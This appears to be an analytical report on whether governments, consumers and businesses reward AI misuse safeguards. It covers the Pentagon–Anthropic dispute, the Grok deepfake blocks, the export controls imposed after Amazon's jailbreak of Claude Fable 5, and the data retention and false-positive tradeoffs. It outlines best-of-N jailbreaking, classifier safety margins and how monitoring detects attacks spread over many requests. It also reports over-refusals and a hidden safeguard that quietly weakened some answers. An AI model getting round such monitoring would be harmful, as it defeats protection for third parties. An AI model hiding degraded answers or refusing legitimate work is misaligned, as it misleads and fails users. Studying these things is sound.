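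Anthropic objects that the majority has turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. That company might also be a supply chain risk if the power to withhold or alter a service is sufficient to make it one.

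The ruling is more directly relevant to misuse safeguards than the original dispute was. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it from performing certain tasks. That description also fits how a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve gas. The majority feared that Anthropic would use the same technique to block work that the Pentagon considered authorized.

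The judges in Washington also counted past refusals against the company, and these helped support a finding of national security risk. In the California case, the government repeatedly raised similar refusals involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its prompts. The California order doesn't specify what the CDC asked, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases is especially likely to set off a safeguard against biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. She treated the handful of refusals, which were probably false positives, as a minor customer-service matter.

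A developer reading the Washington opinion might reasonably decide to train fewer refusals into models it sells to the military. It wouldn't have to weaken its public models, because it could build a separate version for vetted government users, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over surveillance and weapons, not over its safeguards against terrorists. The court's reasoning could still weaken those safeguards, but nothing yet suggests that the Pentagon intends to use the ruling that way.

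On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but two days later Morse predicted that this one would probably succeed, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

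Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. Mondaq notes that contractors have to act only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### The ChatGPT boycott in numbers

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. Angry users posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT", according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Claude overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US chart on Saturday 28 February and was still first on 3 March. But on Google's store, Claude was fifth and ChatGPT second on Monday 2 March.

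The most striking number came from Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on that Saturday, against an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. A day-over-day figure compares one day only with the day before it:

$$\text{change} = \frac{U_{\text{today}} - U_{\text{yesterday}}}{U_{\text{yesterday}}}$$

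Here $U$ is the number of uninstalls. A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but we can't tell from the percentage how many people that was. If one American user in a thousand deleted ChatGPT on a normal day (an invented figure), about four in a thousand would have deleted it on Saturday. Lee also found that uninstalls over the four days to 3 March averaged three times their usual level. At the invented rate, the extra uninstalls over those four days would come to eight users in a thousand.

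The usual 9% is also misleading. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have multiplied thirteenfold in a month. The average probably reflects ordinary swings. For example, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 100% leaves the total where it began, but the average change is +25%.

Putting consecutive days together gives a better idea of what happened. The last column of this table multiplies Lee's daily changes.

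| United States, change from the day before | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 Mar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | −6% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% | −17% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given | +107% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | +27% |

Saturday's fall in ChatGPT downloads mostly reversed a rise on Friday. The drop in daily users was probably mostly the usual weekend lull, since the number was only 2% higher a week earlier. Visits to ChatGPT's US website fell more, by 17%, but Lee compares them with visits on a Monday, when more people are at work.

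Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 60% over the same two days, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

ChatGPT still had 60 times as many people using it on phones as Claude did. On Monday 2 March, during the boycott, Claude's daily users worldwide rose 10% and ChatGPT's rose 3%. If the 60-to-1 ratio also holds for daily users, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many users that day as Claude did.

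The boycott's organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every supporter had been a regular user and left for good, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of its weekly users. Many supporters probably didn't leave for good, since joining an online campaign is easier than changing a habit.

Lee's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they can't show how long the anger lasted. By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 300 million in about half a year. That gain was 120 times the boycott's claimed size. ChatGPT might have grown a little faster without the protest, and total users are a poor guide to lost income if the people who left were mostly paying subscribers. But the loss was too small to interrupt ChatGPT's growth, so it gives OpenAI little reason to turn down the next military contract.

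### Why people moved to Claude

Claude was already climbing Apple's US chart before the Pentagon dispute became major news. It ranked 124th on 28 January, according to Sensor Tower, and 42nd just before Anthropic released Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Claude had stayed in the top ten since the advertisements, but by Lee's figures it was more than 20 places below first on 22 February. If Lee is right, Claude then rose to first in less than a week, and the dispute probably caused much of that rise. If Claude was already in the top ten, the dispute added only a few places.

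Other things also drew people to Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* noted that several recent product launches had made Claude popular, particularly with businesses. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing memories from other chatbots, which made it easier to leave ChatGPT. US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose 9% over the two days when Claude's doubled, compared with Gemini's usual rise of 2%.

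For some people the protest was about party politics. Axios reported that users explaining why they had left ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a political group supporting Trump. After Trump called Anthropic a left-wing company, installing Claude was an easy way to oppose him, even for people with no view on autonomous weapons.

The terms of the two companies' deals may also have differed less than the boycotters assumed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which he described as the same core limits Anthropic had wanted. He added that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". That could mean OpenAI's limits go no further than existing law, which Amodei worried left a gap on surveillance. In a leaked memo to his staff,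 Amodei dismissed OpenAI's announced protections as "safety theater".

Users choosing an app that weekend had little to go on besides these competing accounts. Their choice was sound if Amodei was right, but if Altman was right, they punished OpenAI for terms much like the ones they admired Anthropic for demanding. xAI was a more obvious target because it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems that same month, yet the users' slogan named only ChatGPT.

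Consumers can react to a dispute about how a developer lets people use its AI. They did not react similarly when DeepSeek's R1 answered every harmful request in tests, even though the results were public and easy to understand. One likely reason is that Americans who feared mass surveillance could imagine themselves as its targets. The dispute also involved a deadline, an insult from the president and a rival company that people could blame. Claude's surge is weak evidence that users would reward a developer for improving its safeguards against biological weapons, because such improvements give them much less to react to.

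## When have governments acted against weak misuse safeguards?

Unlike customers, governments can take a careless developer's product away from everyone. In 2026, they did so in two cases because a misuse safeguard had failed. In January, three Asian countries blocked Grok for producing sexual images of real people without their consent. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak.

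These governments acted as regulators rather than buyers. But a forced shutdown reduces a developer's sales, as a boycott does, and it could give developers a reason to protect their models against misuse even if customers give them none.

### Grok's sexual images

People had used Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs since at least May 2025. The practice spread much faster after Grok gained an "edit image" button shortly before Christmas, according to *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's version of an AFP report. The button let users alter any picture on X. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users also had Grok undress children and show some of them being physically harmed.

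Estimates of the number of images vary. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in a few days. Vergnolle cites the same group's research for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A separate analysis counted 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in early January, 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined. At that rate Grok would have needed almost 19 days to make 3 million, so the two analyses probably used different definitions or covered different stages of the craze.

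Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of one another.

| Country | Blocked Grok | Restored access | Days blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February | 22 |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 |

These governments cited weak misuse safeguards, which almost none of the governments that banned DeepSeek had done. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights. The Philippines cited its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. Unusually, better safeguards were a condition of returning to the market. Malaysia ended its block after X added safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

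xAI had to do fairly little before Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok. On 9 January, Grok's account on X stopped making images for people who didn't pay, but anyone could still use the editing button or Grok's own website and app. On 14 January, xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. CBS News reported on 26 January that X and Grok still let users do this, and by then both countries had restored access. Grok may have behaved differently there, but xAI had not solved the problem everywhere.

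By 19 March xAI had limited Grok's image generator to paying subscribers on its website and app as well. Payment records make abusers easier to trace, so the limit offered some protection, but it also gave people a reason to pay for the tool behind the scandal. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

All three blocks were responses to the images, which had identifiable victims and broke existing laws, and none concerned catastrophic misuse. No country had blocked Grok eleven months earlier, when Vox reported its advice on terrorist attacks. Such advice has no visible victim unless someone carries out the attack.

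### Investigations without fines

Richer countries mostly investigated. French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, and investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Elon Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and 35 state attorneys general told xAI to stop allowing the images. Japan asked X's local subsidiary for improvements under an AI law that has no explicit penalties. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image tools had violated the country's privacy law.

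None of this seems to have led to a fine for the images by December 2026. The European Commission fined X €120 million before the editing button existed, and Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) shows that the fine was already news on 5 December 2025. It is one of only three penalties so far under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission opened its Grok case in late January 2026, and in December Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

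These investigations may do little for safeguards even if they succeed, as the British case shows. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is more (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). But on 3 February it decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The duties Ofcom can enforce apply to services where users share content, so it can penalize X for failing to keep the images from its users, but not xAI for building a model that makes them.

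By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. Its one reported success was finding that some accounts with no proof of age could access pornography on X, a separate problem that X fixed at once.

The EU also banned AI systems that undress people in images without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or operate these systems in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Antena 3 reports that EU governments and the European Parliament added the ban because of the Grok scandal. The ban is probably the most lasting result, because it binds every developer and does not depend on a new scandal. However, it covers only this kind of image, not more dangerous misuse.

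### Apple, Google and Grok's users

Apple and Google could have hurt xAI faster than any regulator by removing its apps from their stores. Three Democratic senators asked them to, and on 15 January a coalition called Get Grok Gone delivered letters arguing that the apps broke the companies' rules. People were still using Grok's app in March, when xAI restricted its image tool. The European Commission has since told both companies to check their stores for apps covered by the new EU ban.

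The evidence on whether Grok lost users overall is less clear. The large number of images shows that many people wanted the feature, but it doesn't measure how many, since one person can make hundreds. Kimi's brief lead over Grok in daily downloads was still newsworthy in July 2026, so Grok's use probably hadn't collapsed. Grok may have lost a moderate number of users, or it may have gained some.

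US federal agencies took no comparable action. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, contrasts the European investigations with the US government's continued use of Grok. He isn't neutral, because he wants Grok out of government, but the contrast is accurate. Less than four months after his article appeared, the US government did act over a failed Anthropic safeguard.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

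In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

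| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls after learning of Amazon's report, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's response in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and reports that his own access stopped at 9:59 that evening.

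The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but not Americans. As the law firm Steptoe explains, a company needs a federal licence to supply a controlled product to a foreigner abroad. The order also applied inside the United States because giving a foreign national access there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

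### How the classifiers and the safety margin work

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check for dangerous cybersecurity work, dangerous biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation by competitors. When a classifier detects one of these, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

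Developers must set how suspicious a request has to look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic blocks clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of working exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find software flaws, which both defenders and attackers look for. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless but close to ambiguous, and it calls this extra band the safety margin. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually gets only something harmless.

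A wider margin produces more false positives, and their number rises quickly because harmful requests are so rare. For example, if 100 requests in every million are harmful, a classifier with a narrow margin might catch 95 of them and wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, while one with a wide margin might catch 99 and wrongly block 4%.

| Invented figures, per million requests | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
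|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 39,996 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The wide margin stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 30,000 more harmless ones, or about 7,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That tradeoff is clearly worthwhile if one missed request could shut down a hospital network, and clearly not if it would only reveal a flaw that anybody could find. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes each false positive less of a problem, since the user still gets a decent answer.

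According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier release. It sent most biology and chemistry requests, dangerous or not, to Opus 4.8. It also began storing all traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Before the government issued its order, Anthropic had already been criticised for restricting Fable too much. Fable also had a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers about how to build powerful AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that open-source researchers and AI safety experts had objected, and that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make this safeguard visible. The government's order, which implied that Anthropic had restricted Fable too little, came within four days of the model's release.

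### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said in a brief account that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold identified the partner as Amazon. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could get past the guardrails in the same way. Axios reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon's concern is more credible because its cloud business sells access to Fable, which gave it a commercial reason to keep quiet. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also supported the order.

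Anthropic agrees that the jailbreak worked but disputes its importance, saying it reached only into the safety margin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

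Anthropic ran these tests itself while its best product was offline and a stock market listing was ahead, so it had a strong reason to want this result. But it named competitors' models that anyone can try, and Amazon or the government could easily have exposed a false claim.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, but the department had announced the end of the controls that day and would have had good reason to object if Anthropic had misrepresented CAISI's researchers.

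Several outside experts thought the order was a mistake. Steptoe quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, who called the blanket restriction "highly questionable". Security specialists led by Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. They were right that defenders lost access, because the order also removed Mythos 5 from organisations using it to find and repair flaws.

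Anthropic's own launch announcement contains better evidence for caution. Outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. An official who read that would have had good reason to think more jailbreaks might follow Amazon's.

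The jailbreak alone doesn't easily explain why the order included Mythos 5. Mythos didn't have Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, so nobody needed to get past them to misuse it. Officials may have worried about foreigners having any access to models this capable, and the jailbreak may have persuaded them to act.

### What the fix cost

Anthropic brought Fable back online with one new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. After Fable's return, some users complained about blocked coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

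The security gain was probably small. Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were accurate, the new classifier mostly changes which Claude model answers.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power to help test them, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. These promises could matter more than the classifier, since they let officials find weaknesses before a release. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the "appropriate safeguards" around Mythos 5. In his public statement about Fable, he mentioned only "alignment across the US Government" and American leadership in AI.

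### What does the order reward?

The order applied to a developer with some of the heaviest safeguards in the industry. Models with weaker safeguards stayed on sale, including some that could apparently do the same work. A rival could conclude that safeguards don't protect a company from government action, and that selling a slightly less capable model with poor safeguards is the safer business choice.

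The best defence of the order is that risk depends on capability as well as safeguards. A rough formula is

$$\text{expected harm} = n \times p \times h$$

where $n$ is the number of people who try to misuse the model, $p$ is the chance that each gets past the safeguards, and $h$ is the extra damage each can then do, compared with what he could have done using other tools. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each of two models. The first model stops nobody but adds only $1,000 of damage per attacker, so the expected harm is $1 million. The second stops 98% of them, but each of the 20 who get through can do $1 million more damage. The expected harm is $20 million, although the second model has far better safeguards. These figures are invented, but the logic is sound, and it justifies a stricter standard for the most capable models.

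Anthropic had used the same reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before Fable's release, the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public model of this class. Because Anthropic gave capability as its reason for withholding a model, it can't easily object when a government also considers capability.

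The formula supports the order, though, only if the jailbreak gave users something other tools couldn't. If Anthropic's tests are right, $h$ was close to zero for Amazon's jailbreak, and so was the expected harm. The government would then need to argue that the jailbreak was a warning of worse ones. That was a reasonable fear on 12 June, when officials had seen the model for three days and hadn't had time to test much. It would justify a short suspension while CAISI investigated, which is roughly what happened, but it wouldn't explain why the officials' letter to Anthropic gave no details of the problem they wanted fixed.

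The US government can use export controls to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but it can't recall a Chinese model whose weights people have already downloaded. This explains part of the unequal treatment, but not why the government took no action against GPT-5.5, which is American.

Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon over its supply chain risk designation, and Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials had asked first, the order was less sudden than Anthropic made it seem in its statement, and a developer on better terms with the White House might have settled the matter in private.

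Despite these faults, the order made a developer lose sales because of a possible cyberattack on other people, which customers in the earlier cases had not done. Anthropic now has a strong reason to find jailbreaks first, and has started paying more attention to outside reports of them. It also has a reason to keep its safety margin too wide, since false positives mostly harm its users, while another jailbreak could take the whole product offline. Amazon's experience could discourage the next company that finds a flaw from reporting it, if that company expects a quiet report to lead to a shutdown that disrupts its own customers.

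Developers could respond more sensibly if they knew what would trigger an order. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes and how easily attackers could learn it. Anthropic benefits from the first criterion because Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on it, but it is still the right thing to measure, since it corresponds to $h$ in the formula. The scale is voluntary, and governments are not obliged to use it.

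### Later action against other developers

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold describes this as a request, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the limited preview "government-mandated". OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It released the GPT-5.6 models widely in July. The government does not appear to have used export controls to shut down another developer's model in the following months.

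The White House gave GPT-5.6's advanced capabilities as its reason for the review and didn't cite a jailbreak. OpenAI could perhaps have shortened the delay by showing officials strong safeguards, but it could have avoided the review only by building a less capable model. A developer whose models are a few months behind the leaders' faces no such review or delay, however easily people can misuse its models.

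## Do businesses choose AI suppliers for their misuse safeguards?

Businesses can judge a supplier's safeguards better than consumers can. They employ lawyers and security specialists, negotiate their own contracts and can ask for test results before they sign. Yet companies that explained their choices between 2024 and 2026 mostly said they wanted to protect their own data, find the best model for a task and buy from suppliers they already knew. A misuse safeguard did become an issue for large companies in June 2026, because they objected to it.

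Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that businesses do choose suppliers for their safeguards. It has some of the heaviest safeguards in the industry, and its annualized revenue reportedly rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Its models' coding ability probably explains much more of that growth than its safeguards do, although nobody has properly separated the two effects.

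### What companies told surveyors

The survey result that looks most favourable to safeguards comes from 2024, when Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, asked organisations why they had moved to a new language model. In the passage Willison (2024) quotes, 46% cited "security and safety considerations", 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. These total 173%, so respondents could give more than one reason, and the top four were within five percentage points of each other.

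The category also combines data security with misuse prevention. A bank worried only about leaking its customers' records would have chosen the same answer as one that didn't want its supplier to help terrorists. Menlo's own account of the switching points to performance, since it says some companies left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the latter "became state-of-the-art".

A survey by Kong (2025) used a narrower category: 31% of respondents named "security and data privacy compliance" as their top factor in choosing a supplier. This category clearly refers to protecting the buyer. The true share may be lower, because Kong sells software for managing companies' connections to AI models and profits when companies worry about security and privacy.

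Kong also found that 51% of respondents thought open-source models were better than proprietary ones or would become so. A company that runs such a model on its own servers keeps its data to itself, but the developer can't monitor how anyone uses the model. Buyers who care most about data security may therefore prefer the products with the weakest misuse safeguards.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. According to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. With 100 respondents, each figure could be off by eight to ten percentage points by chance alone.

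The reasons these officers gave had little to do with misuse. The specific job they wanted done mattered most in choosing a model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now*. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 65% preferred products from their existing suppliers when available, because of trust, integration with their systems and simpler purchasing. Those who preferred proprietary models to open ones cited faster improvement, a shortage of AI specialists on their staff and data security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. "Trust" could include confidence that a supplier guards against misuse, but it could just as easily refer to other matters, such as reliable billing.

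Surveys of this kind differ even on which company leads the market. The a16z survey gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models, while PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* gave Anthropic 32% of the market and OpenAI 25% as of mid-2025. Different samples and definitions could explain the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points in either survey.

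### Why Microsoft kept its staff off Fable 5

Many large companies use AI under zero data retention terms, which Anthropic's earlier Claude models allowed. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping every request and answer for 30 days. It could keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. The new rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, and they could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

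Anthropic had a sound technical reason for the rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, were 1% (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds would be 95%. If Anthropic deletes each request right after answering it, nobody can later tell that one person sent all 300. Keeping requests for a month lets its software match the near-copies, and Anthropic can then close the account. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also easier to recognise across many requests than in a single one.

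On 10 June Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. The lawyers were concerned about customers' data and confidential business information. Okemwa, in *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, adds the worry that an investigation of flagged content could expose Microsoft's secrets to a rival company.

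Microsoft probably objected to the retention rule itself, since it singled out the one Claude model with that rule. Employees could still use other Claude models, according to Techzine's *Microsoft is exploring the use of Claude Fable*. Favouring its own products is a less likely motive for the legal review, although Microsoft was already moving its developers from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to its own GitHub Copilot and planned to end their Claude Code licences on 30 June.

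Microsoft sold Fable 5 to its customers and let them decide whether to use it, although its lawyers had not settled whether Microsoft's own secrets could go to Anthropic. GitHub, Microsoft's software development platform, offered the model on the day of its release but left it off by default. Administrators at business customers acknowledged the retention rule by turning it on (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft also offered Fable 5 as an optional preview in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and warned customers that Anthropic would control how their data was stored.

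The restriction made little difference at first, because US export controls took Fable 5 offline for everyone two days after The Verge's report. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic appears to have announced how the legal review ended, but by September Anthropic had offered large customers a workaround.

### How customers changed the retention rule

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the customer's requests.

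Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including members of a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. According to Anthropic, most of the companies understood why it wanted to retain data, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. Adding a supplier that stores sensitive data can require a company to notify all its customers and rewrite its contracts with them. Some companies also handle legal or drug-safety records that only authorised staff may see.

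The endorsements in Anthropic's announcement are mostly about who holds the data. A bank welcomes that its logs will stay in a "Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys", and Stripe, a payments company, values keeping its conversation logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic chose these statements, so they can't show what customers in general think. But Anthropic would have had good reason to include a customer's praise for preventing biological attacks on third parties if any customer had offered it.

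Willing (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that business customers are beginning to influence how AI companies design their safety systems. That seems right, though the headline overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default. Only eligible customers could use Fable models with zero data retention while they waited for EFS, and only for internal work.

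During that wait, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but the company has given up the stored record it had called necessary for finding attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if somebody abuses it, and banks are unlikely to launch cyberattacks themselves. The larger danger is that a criminal steals a bank's login and uses it to run an attack.

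EFS may recover most of what the exemption gave up. It could also make misuse monitoring valuable to the buyer, because a company wants to know if an intruder is using its account. Few safeguards that protect strangers also protect the customer, and companies may well choose a supplier for this one. However, an attack spread across several companies' accounts could be harder to detect if each company stores its own data, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it would link the activity across those accounts.

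Competition probably made Anthropic act faster. In August OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' requests. A company unhappy with Anthropic's rule would soon have had another supplier to choose. Good misuse safeguards may therefore survive in the business market only if they don't require customers to hand over their data.

### What false positives cost

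The retention rule affected companies that had insisted on zero retention, but false positives could affect anyone whose harmless work looked dangerous. False positives became more common after Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

Anthropic's own test results give a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce performance. Its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions on security and life-science work, and only vetted customers can use it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports these scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents.

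| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% |

If the safeguards caused the whole gap between the first two rows, they stopped Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have done. Part of the gap could be chance, and an ordinary company's work may set off the classifiers less often than this test does. Fable 5.1 still scored 18.5 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, more than three times the number of points it may have lost to its safeguards. A customer choosing purely on coding would put up with the false positives, which may be why, despite complaints about Fable, no large company appears to have said publicly that it dropped Claude because of blocked requests.

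Anthropic nevertheless treated the complaints as a commercial problem. It presented Fable 5.1 as an answer to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", and offered fewer interruptions from safeguards. The new biology safeguards were triggered by harmless elementary biology and medical questions 85% less often than the ones Fable 5 had at launch. The cybersecurity safeguards interrupted Claude Code users about 60% less often per session.

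Some of that second improvement, the 60%, came from allowing more kinds of requests rather than from judging requests more accurately. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was now openly selling that capability.

### Customers who want fewer safeguards

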